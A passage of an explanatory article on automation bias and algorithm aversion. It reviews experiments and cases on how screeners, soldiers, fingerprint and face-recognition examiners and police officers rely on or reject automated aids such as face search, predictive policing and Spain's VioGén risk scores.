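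How often the screeners complied with the system depended on its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that were correct. In one version, the system gave false alarms on 20 percent of harmless bags, and only 30 percent of its alarms were correct. The screeners ignored about half of those correct alarms. This is closer to disuse than to automation bias, even though the system was far more informative than any dowsing rod. The predictive value would be much lower at a real airport, where bombs are rarer than in an experiment.

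An aid can also do harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. In another experiment, 115 professional screeners sometimes saw an explosives alarm on one part of an image when a gun or knife was in another part. They missed more knives than they did without the misplaced alarm. An antenna that points at the wrong car could affect a search team in the same way.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed and its operators had habitually left it on its automated settings. They tested a much larger group on a military task, with about 9,000 adults from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants practised telling friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and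 tail, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they saw a suggestion from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their answer.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with a suggestion. When the algorithm made the suggestion, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after an AI suggestion, compared with 18 percent for people who got every one right.

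The experimenters described some of the analysts and algorithms as having had "extensive testing and training" and the others as still going through it. Describing them as already tested and trained raised switching by less than two percentage points, and for algorithms the effect was mainly among participants who already trusted AI. Participants switched slightly more often for a human described this way than for an algorithm described this way, so they were not simply deferring to a machine. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because a participant who switches after a correct suggestion has used the aid well.

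In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. One hypothesis was that cadets would be more prone to automation bias, because officers have to decide quickly and may not know enough about AI to recognise its risks. The opposite hypothesis was that cadets would be less prone to it, because West Point teaches them about AI and military technology and they expect to use such systems in combat. The researchers also expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to rely on an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake.

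The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by looking at the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both percentages are low partly because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for skill, AI background and other differences.

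The cadets were clearly less prone to automation bias in this task, but their training may not be the reason. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it was. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and they took part three years after the public. They were also better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. The adjusted comparison accounts for that difference in skill, but it also showed no link between participants' AI background and automation bias, which counts against the idea that learning about AI protects people.

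The hypothesis about algorithm aversion failed. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate the aversion. The count covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If it does, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the algorithm agreed with it would be counted as rejecting the advice.

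Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested an adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the matched public. Relying on such descriptions is reasonable if they are true, but it would not have protected the cadets from the GT200, which Thailand's supreme commander also described as tested.

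### When people see an aid fail

If people trust an aid because of its successes, they should over-rely most on the most accurate aids. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that supports this. People made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is evidence about good aids, but the comparison did not include an aid that was always useless.

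Experiments on how people respond to an aid's errors are more relevant to a useless aid. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

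Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found similar behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion*, which gave the phenomenon its usual name. Participants forecast outcomes such as how well applicants would do in business school. They could earn money for accurate forecasts, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a person, in some experiments themselves. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They had also seen its errors, which they forgave less readily than human ones.

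Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as trusting a bad machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

If people treat useful aids this harshly, they should drop a useless one quickly, as the United Nations peacekeepers in Lebanon did with their ADE 651s. Automation bias therefore better explains why an investigator stops checking highly accurate software than why a soldier keeps trusting a useless device. To explain the soldier's trust, we also need to know why the device's errors did not destroy it. Either the soldier did not see the errors or explained them away.

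Soldiers have few chances to notice the device missing a bomb, because bombs are rare. Suppose that 1,000 cars a day pass a checkpoint, that one car in 100,000 carries a bomb, and that the antenna points at one car in five at random. The soldiers wave through 800 cars a day, but a car bomb arrives only about once every 100 days. The device misses four out of five bombs, so one gets past it about every 125 days. Until then, every "no" from the antenna seems correct. A soldier could learn to trust those readings as a pilot learns to trust a good alerting system, and stop looking for a low back axle or a nervous driver. The attentional account can therefore apply to a useless detector if soldiers judge it mainly by the cars it clears.

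There is some experimental evidence that people follow worthless advice when they cannot easily tell that it is worthless. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether each suggestion would be right or wrong. With only two possible answers, the suggestions were on average no better than chance, yet participants changed their answers in nearly a quarter of the rounds. They switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where the picture completely hid one of the identifying features, than in the easier ones. However, participants had only ten short rounds in which to discover how poor the advice was, whereas someone at a checkpoint may use a tool for years.

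A police tool's errors can go unnoticed even when the base rate is not low. An officer who uses voice stress analysis seldom learns from an independent source whether the suspect lied. In the Houston drug cases, the laboratory found the field tests' errors only after the defendants had pleaded guilty, and the arresting officers may never have heard about them.

False alarms at a checkpoint are much harder to miss. In the example above, the soldiers would stop 200 cars a day and find nothing in nearly all of them. The airport screeners began to ignore their system when 70 percent of its alarms were false, so one would expect soldiers to ignore an antenna whose alarms were nearly all false. They might not, and a second result from Dzindolet and colleagues may explain why. Students who were told why the detector might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve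 the trust. Users of the GT200 had similar explanations for its mistakes, such as tiredness, which both the Mexican officers and the Thai bomb disposal commander blamed.

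## How do computer matches change what examiners and investigators see?

Automation bias is more likely in fingerprint and face searches than at a checkpoint with a useless detector, because the software is often right and a wrong match can look convincing even to someone who examines it closely. Police forces respond that a person always makes the decision, with an operator inspecting the computer's suggestions and an investigator then looking for other evidence. Researchers have mostly studied the operator's part, and found that the rank or label given to a possible match affects both how carefully people look and how similar two faces or fingerprints seem to them.

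### From a photograph to a suspect

In England and Wales, a face search usually begins with footage from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media post. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, officers who want to identify someone in the footage send a picture of that person, known as the probe image, to a colleague trained to use the software. The software compares the probe with custody photographs in the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. It then produces a candidate list of the most similar images. If the operator thinks one of them shows the same person, the image goes to the investigating officer, who is supposed to weigh it against all the other evidence.

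Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, explain that facial recognition software turns each face into a string of typically 128 to 512 numbers and calculates how close two strings are. An agency can set a threshold for how close they must be to count as a match. With a higher threshold, the software produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

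A passport gate makes one such comparison for each traveller, while a police search makes millions. The number of false matches to expect is

expected false matches = N × f

where N is the number of images of other people in the database and f is the chance that any one of them passes the threshold. The European border agency requires automated gates to accept the wrong person in fewer than 0.1 percent of attempts. A search of 16.5 million images at a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 16,500 false matches. Even at one in a million it would produce about 16, and these would be the strangers who look most like the wanted person. On a good photograph the right person will usually score higher than they do. But if the police have never photographed the right person, every candidate is wrong.

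The operator therefore has a hard job. David White and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to pick the eight faces most similar to a target from a database of millions of images. Participants found the target in only 45 percent of the lists that included it, and correctly rejected only 45 percent of the lists that did not. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, but many people who run these searches have no such training. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

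According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), facial recognition systems often show the operator a confidence score for each candidate and whatever the agency knows about the person, such as earlier arrests. The operator may see all of this before judging whether the faces match.

### Ranks, labels and scores

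Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) ran the most realistic experiment on the effect of ranking. Fingerprint software ranks stored prints by their similarity to one from a crime scene, much as face-search software ranks photos. The researchers gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 candidate prints as part of their normal casework. On these lists, the researchers had changed the position of the matching print, so the top print was not necessarily the one the software had rated most similar.

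The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list. When the true match was lower down, they were more likely to reject it or call it inconclusive. When they wrongly declared a match, they more often chose a print near the top, sometimes when the right print was further down the same list.

In ordinary work, examiners are sensible to look hardest at the top of the list, because the right print is usually near the top. They had learned this by using a good tool, much as the pilots in the cockpit studies had learned to trust their alerts. But the habit makes a false match more likely when the right person's prints are not on file, because a stranger's print will still be first.

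In the cockpit studies, people made errors largely because they did not look at the gauges. John Howard and colleagues (2020) found something different when they asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of 12 pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labeled as the same person or different people, and half the labels were wrong. The researchers told some of these volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person.

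The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by about one step on the response scale, whether or not the labels were correct. Yet the volunteers were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones as those who saw no labels. What changed was how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. Psychologists separate these two things by calculating

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true matches a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The result, d′, measures how well someone tells the two kinds of pair apart. Suppose an operator accepts 84 of 100 true matches and 16 of 100 false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2. A "same person" label might make the operator less strict, so that he or she accepts 93 true matches and 31 false ones. That also gives a d′ of about 2.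 The operator is looking just as carefully and has just as sharp an eye, but now accepts nearly twice as many innocent people.

This casts doubt on remedies that tell operators to look harder, since these volunteers were already looking. The term "automation bias" also fits imperfectly, because labels supposedly from a person had as much effect as labels supposedly from a computer, even though the volunteers trusted people less at this task. Part of the apparent deference to a machine may be the ordinary influence of hearing someone else's answer first.

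Howard and colleagues did not use a real algorithm, and their labels, which were wrong half the time, poorly represent modern software. Carragher and Hancock therefore based their simulated aid on the performance of a real algorithm. In five experiments, British volunteers recruited online decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs alone. They then judged another 84, and some of them saw the aid's decision before making their own.

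Aids that were over 90 percent accurate helped a good deal, raising the volunteers' accuracy by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations. But the volunteers consistently did worse than the aid alone. In the first experiment, the aid was wrong on only two of the 84 pairs, and the volunteers knew how accurate it was. Anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 82, but the volunteers overruled many of its correct decisions.

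They also let errors through. In the last experiment, some volunteers had an aid that was wrong on eight pairs that people working alone nearly always got right, and they often failed to correct its errors. So the same volunteers relied too much on the aid in some cases and too little in others, which is a problem for the idea that adding a human check to an accurate system makes it safer. A real operator might do better by using information that the software lacks, such as a scar or a date, but these volunteers had only the two photographs.

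Stewart and Kukucka tested whether a confidence score has a similar effect when people choose from a candidate list. They showed 149 American adults a surveillance camera image of a robber beside three candidates whom a face recognition program had supposedly found. None was the robber. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84 out of 100. In a second task, with a different robber, they randomly assigned each candidate a piece of biographical information instead of a score.

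| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating, 1 to 7 | Times chosen as the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 38 of 110 |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 35 of 110 |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 37 of 110 |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 43 of 84 |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 22 of 84 |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 19 of 84 |

People thought the man with a score of 98 looked more like the robber than the man with a score of 84, but contrary to Stewart and Kukucka's prediction, they were no more likely to pick him. A criminal record in a man's biography, however, roughly doubled his chance of being picked.

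One possible reason is that all three scores were high. A participant who saw 84 out of 100 could reasonably have taken it for a strong match, and the experiment didn't test low scores such as 30. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that stories may sway people more than numbers. They also point out that the men in the score task were white and those in the biography task were black. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to match faces of another race, so the biography task may have left more room for bias. Participants also paid poor attention. Only 21 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true.

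The most worrying result is that about 74 percent of participants in the first task picked one of the three innocent men, although they could have answered "none of them". The experiment had no group who saw the same faces without being told that software had selected them, so it cannot show how much trust in the software contributed. In the second task, 22 people picked a man whose file said he had been in prison at the time. Some may have noticed the word "prison" but missed the date.

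Of these experiments, only Dror's and White's tested professionals. Professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which would protect some suspects. But the order of the list still affected Dror's experienced examiners.

### Contrary evidence in three arrests

A famous fingerprint error shows how strongly the effect can influence experts. After bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. The FBI's computer returned 20 candidates, with Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, ranked fourth. Three FBI examiners concluded that the print was his. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield in May. He spent two weeks in custody before Spain matched the print to an Algerian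 man.

The US Justice Department's inspector general explained the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). A search of a very large database had found a print that was unusually similar to the right one. Once the examiners had found as many as ten points of similarity, they began to see further details in the smudged print from Madrid that were present only in Mayfield's print. They also explained away differences between the prints, and those who verified the match knew a colleague had already made it. This is close to what Howard's team found with labels, except that here the earlier answer changed the details the experts saw as well as how strict they were.

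The contrary evidence was easier to find in the best-known face recognition case, which Kashmir Hill described in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020). In 2018 a man stole watches from a Detroit shop, and the Michigan State Police searched for his face using a still from the shop's video. One of the candidates was Robert Williams, whose old driving licence photograph was in the database. The document sent to Detroit's detectives stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification, only an investigative lead.

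The detectives put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. They had not found out where he was at the time of the theft. When an officer showed him the still during questioning, Williams held it beside his face to show that it was someone else.

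In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after using face recognition to investigate a case of public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams said in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* that the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. Face recognition software doesn't use height. An officer could have compared the two heights in seconds, but the victim had picked Williams out of a set of photographs.

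In both face cases, a witness's identification seemed to confirm the computer match, but it was much weaker evidence than it appeared. A face search selects people because they look like the person in the picture. A witness who then sees one of them in a line-up with five people chosen by other means is likely to pick the lookalike, whether or not he is guilty. The detectives may have believed they were checking the match, but the line-up mostly tested the same resemblance again. Checks on height, whereabouts or a phone's location do not depend on resemblance, so they could have exposed the mistake.

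Cases like these are weak evidence of how often such arrests happen. They became public because the accused could show they were innocent. No count includes people who plead guilty or never learn that police used face recognition.

### What inspectors and observers found

The best recent evidence on ordinary practice is a November 2026 report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales. The report covers retrospective facial recognition (RFR), meaning searches that police run after a crime. The inspectorate found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers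 relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

An investigator who thinks a match is evidence has misunderstood the rules, and may be willing to check other things when told to. An investigator who knows it is only a lead but still skips the enquiries is closer to automation bias, though a heavy caseload could produce the same behaviour. The inspectors found examples of both but gave no rate for either, so "a small number" is the best available guide to how often over-reliance led to a bad decision.

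CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that police ran 291,341 facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. The 74 percent figure does not measure how many candidates were the right person. In Scotland, a joint review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches by the national police force, or about 2 percent. The Scottish figure covers a different force and includes searches of a child abuse image database, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, officers who regularly receive candidates need to know that a search normally returns possible matches, and that useful leads may be much rarer.

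The inspectors found that operators sometimes uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces in them, which made matching harder. The software was also more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. If investigators skip the later checks, people from these groups are more likely to be wrongly arrested too. Some forces did not always log their searches, which makes it difficult to trace a wrongful arrest back to a wrong match. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had similar concerns. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator's auditors found lower compliance for retrospective searches than for live ones, and asked for better training and record keeping.

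In 2025 the same inspectorate had also urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run any available image through the databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police can follow that advice and still check matches carefully, but it gives the same number of investigators more candidate lists to review.

Live facial recognition leaves much less time to question a match. Cameras scan people in the street, and the software alerts the police when a face resembles someone on a watchlist. An operator then decides, as the person walks away, whether nearby officers should stop them. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched six of the London police's trials and described them in the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They concluded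 that there was a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone, although the official position was that people, not the software, made the decision.

Operators showed both deference to the system and some independent judgement. Of 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray could analyse, operators rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and 14 of them, nearly two-thirds, turned out to be the wrong person. Some of these mistakes may have been unavoidable when operators had only a few seconds to compare two similar faces. Stopping someone to ask for identification is also a way of checking a match, though it burdens the person stopped.

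Fussey, now at the University of Southampton, saw the same problem in the 2026 inspection. He noted that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of such systems, but the inspectors gave examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value.

### The case for the software

Defenders of face recognition have a good argument that the software itself works. Carragher and Hancock accept that many current systems outperform all but the very best human observers, even with difficult photographs, and the algorithm behind their simulated aid easily beat their volunteers. Live systems also seem to have improved since the London trials. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces, leading to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to police figures reported by Bot Mutiny, although a civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated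 the error rate. The British government says in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year and needs stronger safeguards and an independent watchdog.

Systems that are highly accurate on good images are less accurate in police work, because crime footage is often dark, blurred or taken from above. Errors are also more common for some groups than others. CaraComp cites research on a leading system in March 2025, which wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The two rates may both be very small, but even a small rate can produce many false matches in a search of millions of photographs.

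When an arrest goes wrong, police chiefs tend to blame the investigation. In 2023, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not visibly pregnant. The city's police chief, James White, blamed poor investigative work and defended the facial recognition software. He had a point, because the software had returned a woman who looked like the suspect, as it was designed to do, and had no information about the pregnancy. His predecessor, James Craig, had said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if the police used it alone.

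Critics and defenders agree on more here than they did over the GT200, whose sellers denied the test results. The evidence indicates that face search can be very good at finding leads, but it discredits treating a lead as an identification. The makers, the police guidance and the document in Robert Williams's case all ruled that out. Better algorithms will reduce the number of wrong candidates, but they may also give officers fewer reasons to doubt the ones that remain. It also matters how operators and investigators hand responsibility to each other, and whether operators see the scores and ranking before judging the faces.

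## Do police officers follow algorithms they disagree with?

Police officers deciding where a robber has fled or which street to patrol usually have a strong opinion before an algorithm advises them, unlike the people in most of the experiments described so far. Research on such decisions finds less blind trust. Officers tend to accept advice that fits their view and to discount or avoid advice that doesn't. The main contrary evidence comes from Spain, where police reportedly left a computer's assessment of the danger to a woman unchanged in 95 percent of cases.

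### The Dutch police experiment

In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether police officers would trust a computer's advice even when it contradicted their professional knowledge, as automation bias predicts, or trust it more when it agreed with them, as confirmation bias predicts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that fits what one already believes.

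Contacts in four local police departments sent an online survey to about 400 officers with street experience, and 124 of them completed at least one of its three scenarios. The scenarios described a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. Each came with a map showing two places where the officer could help cut off the escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them, and the officer then chose where to go.

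The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand about which place they would normally favour. Officers said, for example, that cash machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so a place near the motorway entrance matched their judgement and the other place contradicted it. The researchers randomly assigned which place the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. The reason was either that robbery suspects often flee by motorway or, for the other place, that it would stop them from reaching the neighbouring town.

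Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. The averages come from 294 completed scenarios.

| Advice | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice that matched their own judgment 0.38 points more than advice that didn't (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Giving a reason for the advice raised trust by 0.13 points, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the true effect could be zero.

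Officers rated their trust in even the contradicting advice above the midpoint of 4, so Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Trust was also only weakly linked to behaviour. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of choosing the recommended place by about 1.28. Under their equation, the difference in trust between contradicting and matching advice would raise the share of officers following the advice only from about 57 to 59 percent. Matching advice may have affected officers' choices in other ways, but the article does not directly compare how often they followed each kind.

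The design could have made the effect look smaller or larger than it is. The researchers did not ask each officer for a first choice, so some officers probably agreed with advice that was supposed to contradict them, which would shrink the measured gap. But among officers who were given no reason for the advice, those who received matching advice also trusted technology more in general than those who received contradicting advice, which could have widened the gap. Among officers who were given a reason, general trust in technology was nearly equal, and the gap in trust in the advice was half as large.

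Neither place on the map was known to be correct, so the experiment could not measure commission errors. Some officers chose a place without AI advice, but the researchers left this group out because it did not fit the hypotheses. Comparing the other officers with this group could have shown how many people the advice influenced.

There is also a question of whether trusting matching advice more is a bias at all. Suppose an officer is 80 percent sure that the robbers took the motorway, and that the software picks the right one of two routes 70 percent of the time. If it recommends the motorway, there is a 90 percent chance that it is right. If it recommends the other route, the chance is

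(1 − p) × a / ((1 − p) × a + p × (1 − a)) = 0.14 / 0.38 = 37 percent

where p is the officer's confidence and a is the software's accuracy, assuming that the two make their mistakes independently. The result is above one half only when a is greater than p. An officer who knows more than the software should therefore overrule it, and one who knows less should give way. Selten and colleagues did not measure how sure the officers were or whether they had good reason to be, so their result fits sensible judgement as well as confirmation bias.

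### Selective adherence

Agreeing with a machine that confirms one's prior view is harder to defend when that view is a stereotype. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits one's prior view and ignoring it when it does not. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

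In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The labels in the face-matching experiments similarly had an effect whether they came from a computer or a person.

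The third experiment, the only one on officials, repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm either, but they also did not show the selective adherence to stereotypes found among the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results when they accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Their explanation is plausible, but officials may also just differ from the public, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

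### Explanations for retired officers

If officers discount algorithmic advice that contradicts them, a fuller explanation might help them see when the algorithm is right. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. The researchers chose retired officers partly because serving officers were hesitant to take part.

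In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a "hotspot" on a map for a police patrol. An AI assistant then recommended a hotspot, and they made a final choice. Depending on the group, the assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. The explanations covered past crime, the weather and how confident the system was, among other things.

No form of explanation made people better at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Retired officers who saw the written and visual explanations together rated their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers, but they did not make better decisions. The difference in trust could easily be due to chance, because the 12 officers were divided among four groups. The result for the public is more reliable, because each group had 45 people. Members of the public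 found the visual and combined explanations more useful than no explanation, but neither their trust nor their decisions improved measurably.

On average, the officers chose correctly in four rounds and the public in three. The researchers had decided in advance that the assistant would be right in four rounds and the notes in five, so anyone who always followed the notes would have beaten both groups' averages. These scores are a poor guide to skill at real police work because the researchers set the "correct" hotspots themselves instead of taking them from actual crimes.

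In their comments, half of the officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves first and looked at the recommendation afterwards. Members of the public more often followed the assistant directly, and 12 of them said they did so when an explanation was too hard to follow. A long explanation can therefore increase reliance because checking it is too much work. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) are more hopeful. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, they argue that a well-designed explanation can still be one of several influences that push an officer towards appropriate reliance.

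### Predictive policing in practice

Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Researchers who have watched or interviewed its users have found a good deal of resistance. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin described fieldwork in a large American police department and a criminal court. Managers promoted algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgement, but officers and legal staff feared that the software would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some put off using it, and others obscured the data it depended on.

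Ajay Sandhu and Pete Fussey found more concern about accuracy in their article on British police forces, also published in 2021. Many officers who took part in trials of predictive software were sceptical of it because they knew that errors and biases in the data could distort its forecasts, and a few were reluctant to use it.

Officers who resist software because they distrust its data might come to accept a better version, but those who dislike being monitored have the same reason to avoid good software as bad. Their resistance therefore doesn't specifically protect against faulty tools.

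Snow found a similar pattern in interviews with frontline public workers about algorithmic tools (*From satisficing to artificing*, 2021). The workers most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. However, people may be unwilling to tell an interviewer that they simply do what the computer recommends. The pilots in the engine-fire experiment had described themselves as much more careful than they were.

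The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, probably lost little by neglecting its crime-prediction software, made by Geolitica (formerly PredPol). A police captain said that the department had hardly used the software and had dropped it. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 of the software's predictions from 2018 with the crimes later reported in Plainfield. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. All the predictions were for places that officers had not patrolled, so patrols could not have lowered the figure by deterring crime.

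That low success rate means little without the base rate, which here is how often areas picked at random would have had a matching crime. Still, an officer who followed the predictions would have made more than 200 visits for each matching crime, and so would have had difficulty telling the predictions from random ones.

### VioGén and the 95 percent figure

Spain's VioGén system seems to show the opposite behaviour. The interior ministry launched it in 2007 to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the version introduced in 2019. When a woman reported violence, officers marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software added up the weighted answers and assigned one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". This level determined how much police protection she received.

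Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers kept the automatic score in 95 percent of cases, a figure it credits to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* gives the same figure and also dates it to a 2014 study. The figure therefore predates both the 2019 questionnaire and the current system, which Spain introduced in January 2025 under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025*. Eticas's audit also says at one point that 95 percent of officers left the score unchanged. That is a different claim, because officers could keep the score in 95 percent of cases even if every officer sometimes changed it.

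Even for 2014, the figure is hard to interpret because, according to Eticas, officers could raise a score but not lower it. Suppose they disagreed with the software in 10 cases out of 100, and thought the score too low in five and too high in five. If they raised the first five but could not lower the other five, they would keep 95 percent of the scores without ever deferring to the software.

An officer could also disagree without it showing in that figure. The officer filled in the questionnaire, and could have marked a doubtful indicator as present to get a higher score, so that no override was needed. There is no evidence of how often this happened, but it would resemble the data manipulation that Brayne and Christin described.

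Some facts point towards over-reliance. In 2021, 87 percent of active cases were at the two lowest levels, so officers had plenty of room to raise scores if they were worried. Eticas cites a 2020 study by Estévez Mendoza, which found that officers relied more on the automatic scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. The extra work should have made no difference if officers had left scores unchanged only because they agreed with them.

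Whether officers were wrong to leave the scores unchanged depends on how accurate the scores were. VioGén was not a discredited tool like the GT200. AlgorithmWatch reports predictive accuracy of between about 0.66 and 0.8, where chance is 0.5, so the scores were useful, but an attentive officer might still judge many cases better. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Legal scholars such as Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, discuss VioGén as a case of automation bias. Establishing that would require cases in which officers kept a score despite good evidence against it, and the 95 percent figure does not show how many there were.

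### Why the findings differ

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The Dutch experiment measured officers' trust in advice they had reason to doubt, while the Spanish figure covers every case, including those where the officer and the software agreed. But there are also reasons to expect real differences in behaviour.

One factor is how strong the officer's prior view is. Dutch officers had learned from training and experience how robbers escape. An officer using VioGén has to predict whether a particular man will again be violent toward a woman the officer may have met only that day. By the formula above, someone with no opinion should follow any advice that is better than chance. The same officer could therefore reasonably ignore a patrol map but accept a risk score.

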